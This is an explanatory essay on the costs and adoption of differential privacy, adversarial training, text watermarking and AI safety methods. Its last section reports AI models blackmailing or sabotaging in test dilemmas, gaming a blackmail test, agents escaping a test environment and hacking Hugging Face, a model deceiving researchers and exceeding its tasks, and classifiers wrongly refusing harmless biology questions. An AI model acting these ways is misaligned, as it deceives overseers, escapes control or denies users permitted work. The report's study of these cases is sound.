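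Census officials had a practical argument for privacy as well as a legal one. Cummings and Sarathy explain that people such as non-citizens and tenants who break occupancy rules may not respond if they fear exposure, which would leave them out of the count. Stronger privacy could therefore make the census more accurate.

Many data users saw only the loss of accuracy. Northwestern IPR's *Differential Privacy's Trade-Offs Matter for Policy Use* (2025) describes how the noise mattered most for small towns and minority groups. The Bureau released test versions so that users could check the accuracy, and raised epsilon when they complained. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critical account, traces the increases from 10.61 to 19.41 and finally to 39.91 for data on individuals. Like LinkedIn's monthly total, the final figure is a worst-case total over many statistics. Even so, the resulting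 guarantee is hard to defend, and many users were still unhappy.

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids "noise infusion" in any statistical product from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must coarsen their figures, for example by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't simply return to what it did before 2020.

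The order makes accuracy the main objective, but rounding has errors too. Suppose 44 people in a village belong to some group, and the Bureau rounds to the nearest ten and publishes 40. Across many such counts, the typical rounding error is about 2.9 people, while differentially private noise with an epsilon of 1 would have a typical error of 1.4. Rounding also doesn't guarantee privacy. If one more person joins the group, the published figure rises to 50, and anyone who knows about the other 44 can tell that the newcomer is in it. But rounding can be more accurate when the Bureau publishes many tables. If it had to split an epsilon of 1 equally among ten tables, the typical error from the noise would rise to about 14 people per count.

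*Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), by APDU, an association of public data users, argues that the ban will mean less privacy, less usable data or both. It reports that even critics of the 2020 method are worried. The Bureau may struggle, for example, to publish detailed figures for the 33 Kansas counties with fewer than 4,000 people. Census leaders said in August that they weren't discontinuing any products (Hart, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, 2026). But they conceded that the rule would make it impossible to publish some data (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, 2026).

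The ban is in force, but the Bureau is still working out how to apply it. It will not revise statistics it has already published, including the 2020 census. It plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey, by 2029. APDU reports that the survey's one-year figures are delayed indefinitely. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because the Bureau's agreements with the states that supply the data require it.

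The census shows that a general legal duty does little to protect a particular technique, though it can't show how differential privacy fares in competition. Title 13 requires confidentiality but doesn't specify a method, so the department could change the method without changing the law. Planners and researchers were also well placed to object to the lost accuracy, because they work closely with census figures and had older ones to compare them with, while few Gboard users would notice a slightly worse suggestion.

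### Why large firms?

Large firms have more users, attract more scrutiny and employ more specialists, and any of these could explain why they dominate the lists of deployments.

A company needs far more users to get accurate statistics when phones add the noise than when it adds the noise on its own server. Thousands of medium-sized companies could use the server method to publish simple statistics with almost no loss of accuracy, but few seem to do so.

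A shortage of skilled staff explains this better. Schneider and colleagues report that most deployments have needed new methods from leading researchers. Free software should help, but OpenDP, one of the main projects, still had no stable release after five years of development. McCormick and Khanna also say that people with the right training in probability and statistics are hard to find. Gilbert and Howarth report in *Cutting through the noise* that even many privacy professionals treat differential privacy as a niche topic.

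The effect of public scrutiny is harder to assess. Campaigners and academics pressed Apple to publish its differential privacy settings, and they would probably not spend the same effort on a small app. That pressure could push a large company to adopt the technique or to improve it later. But researchers find deployments through papers and blog posts, and companies with research departments write more of those, so their deployments are also easier to find.

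Some adopters aren't companies. Cummings and Sarathy list Israel's health ministry, Singapore's government technology agency and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. These organisations don't have a technology giant's profits, but they have sensitive data that they want to share with outsiders. Large technology companies have all the users and specialists they need, yet they still run much of their business on exact personal data, including the predictions they use to choose which ads people see. Skilled staff make differential privacy possible, but a firm also needs a reason to want noisy data, and most firms already have exact data.

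## Which costly techniques did companies reject or withdraw?

Google spent years offering advertisers noisy data in place of exact data, but few wanted it. In October 2025 Google retired most of the tools it had built for this. Firms also seem to have had little interest in adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool. OpenAI held back a text watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies its models' writing, but reversed that decision because of European law.

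### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Third-party cookies help advertisers learn which ads lead to sales. These are small files that a browser stores for a company other than the owner of the website a person is visiting. An advertising company with cookies on many sites can see that someone who clicked on a shoe ad on Monday bought the shoes on Thursday, and what they paid. It can also track that person's visits across those sites.

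In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of replacements that would let it remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser, according to Clifford Chance's *The cookie doesn't crumble after all* (2025). One tool, Attribution Reporting, matched clicks with sales on the user's device. Advertisers could get reports on single clicks, but these had only a few possible values, arrived late and were occasionally false on purpose. For detailed sales figures, advertisers had to rely on totals. A server summed encrypted reports from many browsers and added random noise to the total, as in the central model of differential privacy.

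The noise has to hide the largest amount that one person can add to a total, so the tool also capped that amount. With a cap of $100 and an epsilon of 10, the typical error in a total is √2 × 100 ÷ 10, or about $14. That is negligible for a shoe shop with $20,000 of sales from a campaign. But if the shop compares 500 combinations of website and ad to find which worked best, each combination has only about $40 of sales, and the error is a third of that. The cap would also reduce a $300 sale to $100.

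Advertisers pay less for space when they can't tell whom they are reaching or what works, so websites earn less. In Google's 2024 tests, publishers using its Ad Manager service lost about a third of their automated ad revenue when Google removed the cookies without replacing them. With the Sandbox tools, they still lost about a fifth. Criteo, an advertising company that relied heavily on cookies, put the loss at 60% even with the tools. Its estimate may be too high, given its interest in keeping cookies, but Google had an interest in showing that the tools worked and still measured a large loss.

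The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worried instead that Google, which sells advertising as well as making the browser, would still know a great deal about people from its own services after its rivals had lost their cookies. Movement for an Open Web, an advocacy group, brought the complaint, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. In February 2022 Google made binding commitments not to design the new tools to favour its own advertising services, and the CMA (2022) became responsible for overseeing how Google designed, developed and introduced them.

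Regulation therefore made this privacy technique harder to introduce. No privacy law required Google to remove the cookies, and competition law gave its rivals a way to object. But the regulator didn't force the withdrawal. According to the timeline in the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, Google said again in April 2025 that it would keep third-party cookies, and dropped its plan to prompt users about them. Two months later, the CMA proposed releasing Google from its commitments because of that decision.

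On 17 October 2025 the CMA released Google from its Privacy Sandbox commitments, and Google announced that it would retire ten of the tools, including Attribution Reporting. Anthony Chavez, the Google vice-president in charge, blamed "low levels of adoption", according to PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails*.

As long as Chrome kept third-party cookies, an advertiser that switched to the Privacy Sandbox would exchange exact data for noisy data and gain nothing. The tools made commercial sense only if Chrome was about to remove the cookies. User demand for privacy didn't help much, since Chrome remained the most popular browser even though Safari and Firefox already blocked third-party cookies by default.

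It is also possible that the tools weren't good enough. They recovered less than half of the revenue that publishers lost in Google's test, and Chavez cited industry feedback about their value as well as low adoption. But few companies were using the tools properly during the tests, and an advertising auction works better with more bidders, so the measured loss might have shrunk if everyone had been forced to switch. Nobody can now find out by how much, because Google never removed the cookies for all users.

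### Training a model against attacks

Someone can fool an image classifier by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice to a picture. This works because the model adds up evidence from many pixels.

Each small picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The weights have a typical size of 0.01, and the total for one picture of a cat is 0.5. An attacker can change each number by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The attacker lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one, which reduces the total by about 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or 0.96. The total is now −0.46, so the model labels the picture "dog".

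Adversarial training prepares the model for such changes by looking for the worst one during training:

*choose the model that minimises the average of (the largest error that any allowed change to a picture can cause)*

The part in brackets is an inner search for the worst change, which the software does in steps because a real neural network has no simple formula for it. The software works out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the model's error, changes it slightly, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this perhaps ten times. The outer step then adjusts the model to give the right answer for the altered picture. Each round of the search takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten rounds takes about 11 times as much computing as ordinary training.

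Adversarial training also lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Many faint clues, such as slight differences in texture, help a model tell cats from dogs. An attacker can reverse these clues with tiny changes to the picture, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at MIT found that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from about 95% to 87%. Under a strong attack, the adversarially trained model got about 46% of pictures right, while the normally trained model got almost all wrong.

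Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the loss for 186 adversarially trained models published between 2018 and 2024. The last column compares them with normally trained models of the same or a similar design:

| Benchmark | Models | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
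| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

About half of the comparisons use a related design because no accuracy figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points and the other losses change little. Bunzel also compares the robust models with the best normal model of any design, which gives losses of 7.7 to 29.5 points. Those figures seem less useful for measuring the accuracy lost to robustness, because part of the difference comes from the normal models' better designs and much larger training sets.

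The gap has narrowed over time, but the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection is still 5.9 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best normal model. It gets 93.6% of ordinary pictures right and only 75.3% under attack.

These averages give a rough estimate of how common attacks must be before the technique is worth using. Suppose a firm's normal model is 8.5 percentage points more accurate than a robust model on ordinary pictures, as on ImageNet, but gets every attacked picture wrong, while the robust model gets 46.7% of them right. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when more than about 15% of pictures are attacks. If a mistake under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about one picture in 550. A firm that sorts customers' holiday photos will never face attacks nearly that often, but a firm that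 filters banned images might.

### Why didn't security threats create demand?

Industry surveys are small and don't establish how many firms use adversarial training. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the amount of defence depended on whether an organisation had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This fits the calculation above, since a firm that expects few attacks has little to gain from defending against them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) states that its first study had too few participants to generalise to the whole industry.

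Many firms also can't easily use the technique. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Ten relied on ready-made services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and only two built their systems from scratch. A firm that rents a finished model usually can't retrain it with an inner search. It could instead leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it to clean up or reject suspicious inputs, which Bunzel lists as an alternative.

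Customers don't put much pressure on companies either. They notice when a product mislabels their photos, but they can't see how it would behave under attack. Liability adds little pressure too, because a victim would have to show that somebody manipulated the input and that a better-trained model would have resisted the attack.

Regulation may change this in Europe. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but the high-risk requirements don't start until December 2027 or August 2028 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Even then, a provider could choose a different defence.

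All four forces were therefore weak for most firms. But the rival explanation is also strongest for adversarial training. Even a firm that worried a lot about attacks would have ended up with a less accurate model that, on three of the four benchmarks, still failed on about half or more of the attacked pictures. Training against small changes to every pixel also offers little protection against rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object.

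### How a text watermark works

A text watermark reduces accuracy much less. A language model writes one token at a time, and often several choices would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally the model uses a random number to choose. A watermarked model uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead, which leaves a pattern that only someone with the key can find.

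One method, described by United Nations University, uses the key to put some of the possible words on a "green list" and makes the model more likely to choose them. This changes how often the model uses each word in a given place. A detector then checks whether a text contains more green words than chance would produce.

Google's SynthID-Text avoids that with a kind of tournament. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%. The software draws two candidates at those odds. The key and the preceding words give each possible word a secret score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are settled at random. Over many different sentences, the model still writes "overcast" 60% of the time, but the words it chooses have a score of 1 about 62% of the time, compared with 50% in text written without the key.

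After 200 such choices, watermarked text would contain about 124 ones on average, compared with 100 in other text. Only about one in 2,000 unwatermarked texts would have 124 or more by chance. After 20 choices, the averages would be about 12 and 10, and a quarter of unwatermarked texts would have 12 or more. The real system runs several rounds for each word, which strengthens the watermark, but short passages are still hard to detect.

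The method also requires more than one plausible next word. If the only correct next word is "Mathematica", both candidates will be "Mathematica" and the tournament leaves no trace. This protects the accuracy of facts, sums and code but makes them harder to identify.

### OpenAI's fear of losing users

OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text well before the law required one. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had been developing it for two years. The watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, according to internal documents described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*. The tool was reportedly ready, but OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether to release it.

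OpenAI had survey results showing that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report, quoted by Willison (2024). But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of ChatGPT's users said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark. Even if only a tenth of them meant it, OpenAI would have lost business from about 3% of its users. Most of the benefit would have gone to teachers, publishers and readers, who weren't paying OpenAI for it.

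Evidence from Google suggests that worse text was not the problem with watermarking. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Before that, it tested the method on nearly 20 million live responses, giving some users watermarked answers and others ordinary ones. According to Anthropic, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how often they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

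A test of this kind can detect very small losses in quality, but the ratings couldn't measure whether people would object to the watermark itself. A student who rates an answer highly may still want to hand it in without a hidden mark. OpenAI's survey came closer to measuring that objection.

Some experts think watermarking makes text slightly worse. One told Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response* that quality "does subtly decrease", though most users would be unlikely to notice. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, says quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). A study for the European Commission (2026) found that the methods it examined caused no significant loss of quality and required limited extra computation.

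OpenAI also objected in 2024 that people could easily defeat the watermark by having another AI model reword the text. Google went ahead despite this weakness in its own watermark, so fragility alone probably didn't decide the matter for OpenAI. It seems more likely that a fragile watermark offered OpenAI too little benefit to justify the risk of losing users.

### What the marking laws changed

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a company with a turnover of €20bn could be fined up to €600m.

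California's AI Transparency Act requires less. A 2025 amendment postponed it to the same date, 2 August 2026. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't cover text, so it gives OpenAI no reason to watermark its models' writing.

Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would watermark their text, citing EU law. It said the watermark would apply worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. By early December it had extended the watermark to many older models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, though the watermark may be unreliable on six of them if a developer changes certain settings.

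Dozens of angry users said on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark plan, according to a Business Insider story relayed by 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, cancelled a plan costing at least $100 a month and switched to other companies' tools. He worried that his own writing would be marked after Claude had only translated it or checked the spelling. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same problem for press officers who use Claude to tidy up their drafts. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect the mark, but accepts that a translation will carry it.

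Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations, but it has an interest in saying so, and only a few days had passed. Still, dozens of posts represent far fewer than 30% of users. OpenAI's survey probably overstated the loss, because people often threaten to leave a product and then stay. The law may also have reduced the loss by requiring other large providers to start marking their text too, which left unhappy customers with fewer alternatives.

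OpenAI followed on 5 October, but only where it had to. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes a plan to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere nothing changes by default. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default.

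OpenAI had the watermarking technology for years, and the public supported it, but the company released it only when a regulator could fine it. This is unusually clear evidence that the threat of a fine was the missing incentive. OpenAI still leaves the watermark off for ChatGPT users outside the EU. It says in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that views about the benefits of watermarking are still developing, which may be part of the reason. Google adopted a watermark earlier, without such a law. It may benefit privately, for example by recognising its own models' writing when it collects new training data.

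OpenAI's figures also suggest that the technique has serious limits. When the detector is set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it catches about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It does much worse on mathematics. If someone changes a quarter of the words, detection drops to 17%. Suppose a teacher checks 100 short essays, 20 of them written by ChatGPT. The detector would catch about 16 of the 20 if students handed them in unchanged, but only three or four if they changed a quarter of the words. In either case, it would also wrongly flag about one honest student.

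Teachers can't run this check freely yet. OpenAI gives its detector only to researchers and expert organisations it approves, because of the risk of errors. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. Ball argues that a company can therefore obey the law fully while readers learn nothing from the watermark. The restriction may also make the watermark easier for users to accept, since few of their readers can check for it.

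Anthropic is still evaluating ways to limit its watermark by region. If it finds one, it will have to decide whether to keep watermarking text for customers whose governments don't require it.

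## Do AI safety methods face the same costs and pressures?

A lender can measure how much AUC or profit it loses to a constraint. AI developers use a broader measure, the alignment tax, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one. An aligned system reliably tries to do what people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that aligning an advanced AI would add significantly to its development time. Christiano was more worried that people would compromise on alignment to get a more competent system.

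LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If the tax is total, an aligned system is useless, and people must choose between an unaligned system and none. Between these extremes, Christiano suggests either getting developers to accept the tax or finding methods that lower it. Both happened in the commercial cases. A court settlement made Meta balance the audiences of its housing ads, and free software made monotonic constraints cheap.

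Safety methods can make current AI models less capable, cause them to wrongly refuse requests, require extra computing or delay their release. A developer can often reduce one of these drawbacks by accepting more of another. For example, Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting many wrong refusals so that it could release the model to people in other fields without a delay. A study that measures only one of these drawbacks can therefore underestimate the total burden of a safety method.

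### Reasoning lost to safety training

OpenAI measured an early version of the alignment tax in 2022, when it used people's ratings to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The resulting InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training greatly reduced these losses. The instruction training used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so the training improved the product even though some test scores fell.

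*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues that found similar losses. Training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging several versions of a model was the most effective remedy, but a slight loss remained.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, seemed at first to lose far more accuracy. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, used 1,000 examples to train a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. When the examples contained short, fixed refusals, the share of harmful questions the model answered fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average score on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 it had scored before it learned to reason. When the refusals included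 long reasoning, the score fell only to 56.3, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but one of their results suggested a way to reduce it. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only one point on a science test when the refusals it was trained on came from a related DeepSeek model. Perhaps a model loses less accuracy when the training examples resemble its own writing.

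Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea. They asked a model to put the safety examples into its own words, went back to the original wording wherever a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, and trained the model on the result. The table compares their results with those of Huang's team and a later method. Each study used its own set of tests, so only the changes within a row are meaningful:

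| Study | Model size (parameters) | Safety training | Reasoning score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Fixed refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Fixed refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Fixed refusals, reworded by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
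| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Rewording recovered about three-quarters of the loss, and average safety fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. But with another set of safety examples, rewording raised the reasoning score by just 3.4 points, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the loss.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score, or zero if the score rises. Their method tries to prevent the drop during training, which changes a model's internal numbers a little at a time. At each step, the software works out the change *s* that would most improve safety and the change *r* that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of *s* that works against *r*:

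*corrected s = s − (s · r ÷ |r|²) × r, whenever s · r is negative*

Suppose *s* is (−3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0). Then *s · r* is −3, and the corrected change is (0, 4). The step no longer pushes against reasoning, but its length is 4 instead of 5, so the model learns less about safety from it. The correction protects reasoning only approximately because real training steps aren't infinitely small.

The average scores in the table barely changed, but some individual scores changed more. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, and gains on the other tests made up for less than half of that drop. The correction accounts for only part of the success. Without it, the model scored 90.6 on a maths test instead of 93.1.

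These results suggest that much of the early loss of accuracy came from crude training methods. They are weaker evidence about commercial models, because Huang's safety training took ten minutes on eight chips, while a large developer can mix safety examples with other training for weeks and test many versions.

### Training for the test

A low tax is less impressive if the model is safe only in situations that resemble its training. *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), examined this problem using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

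The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Adding explanations of the ethical reasons for the AI's choices lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to 1%.

Another dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained on it also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour, even though the examples looked much less like the test. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When the team didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

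The cheaper dataset also produced safer behaviour here, so a developer doesn't always have to pay more for safety. But the experiments focused on misbehaviour, so they are weak evidence about how much the training reduced capability.

Training a model on imitations of a safety test can come close to nominal adoption. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of a blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate on that test fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A customer who saw only the blackmail scores would have thought the two models equally safe.

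An outsider may not learn much even from the training examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models trained on identical alignment examples could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on earlier.

### Wrong refusals and extra computing

A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on harmless questions that look dangerous. It refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Extra training on similar harmless questions cut the rate to 22.3%, though the model also became slightly less safe. The test questions were deliberately tricky, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals.

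Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and have a separate classifier screen its conversations. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The next version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

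Most of the saving in computation comes from running the larger classifier only on suspicious conversations. A probe that needs little computation picks these out by checking calculations already made while Claude was writing its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the finished system needs a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that runs on every exchange in full.

Fable 5's biology block was much less precise. In a small outside test published by seconds0, the model's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, including all 15 on high-school biology. It blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions.

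Anthropic sent blocked requests to a less capable model, so most users got a weaker answer instead of none. It said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. A later update cut wrong refusals in biology by about 85%, as 0dev's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards to Reduce False Refusals* reports. Wrong refusals seem to fall quickly once a company can see which harmless requests its classifier is blocking, but they can rise again with each more capable model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that it would block some harmless uses.

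### What a delay costs

OpenAI mostly lost time to safety work in the summer of 2026. AI agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, the journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of another model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. These included its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but kept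 holding back some smaller ones.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

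This is good evidence that a leading developer will give up a finished product over safety, but the commercial loss was probably modest. OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models that month, so customers missed only the improvement over models a few weeks old. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 was due. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

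Pausing a training run can set a company back more than holding back one model, because later models may depend on the result. A company that delays can also lose its place in a market. OpenAI delayed a downloadable model twice within four weeks in the summer of 2025, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched a rival model the same week as the second delay.

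### Rules, lawsuits and insurance

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's own standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Nobody has pointed to a law that would have stopped the release, but some of the practices behind decisions to cancel a model now have legal backing.

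California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1m per violation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's rule on marking AI-generated content, and for a very large company it could be hundreds of times larger than a single Californian penalty.

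OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company's practices meet both laws (OpenAI, 2026). It says that the older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. This separation helps outsiders identify the voluntary practices, which OpenAI can weaken more easily. For comparison, Meta's ad system had much less effect where the company ran it without binding targets.

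OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might weaken its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. "We may adjust our requirements", it said, but only after rigorously confirming that the risks had changed (Fortune, 2025). Under Meta's 2026 settlement, by contrast, limits on teenagers' use become stricter if rivals accept similar ones.

The White House has tried to get several rivals to commit to safety measures at once. In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Unless those standards are specific, auditors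 and companies could end up arguing, as Upstart and its monitor did, over how much performance a company should give up.

Lawsuits put pressure on companies whose products harm identifiable people. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that its GPT-4o model had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. Lawsuits are a weaker threat when the harm is spread across many people or hard to trace to one model.

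Insurers could reward safety by charging careful companies less, but some have tried to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A business without this cover has more reason to buy a reliable model, but it also loses an insurer that might have checked the model.

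### Does safety sell?

One argument that competition favors AI safety methods is that they can also improve the product. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults include ignoring instructions and using applications without permission. A business that lets an AI agent into its files doesn't want either, so correcting these faults makes the product better. InstructGPT was an early example of alignment training that produced a model users preferred. Companies will probably care more about this kind of reliability as they give models longer tasks with less supervision.

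Safeguards can also make it possible to sell a model at all. If Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable 5 without its biology block, we should compare a model that refuses too many questions with having no model to sell. In that case, the block earned the company money, much as noisy data can be valuable to a phone maker that would otherwise collect none.

Staff and investors may reward caution too. OpenAI put a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT on hold after both groups objected, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Shelves Erotic ChatGPT Mode Indefinitely*.

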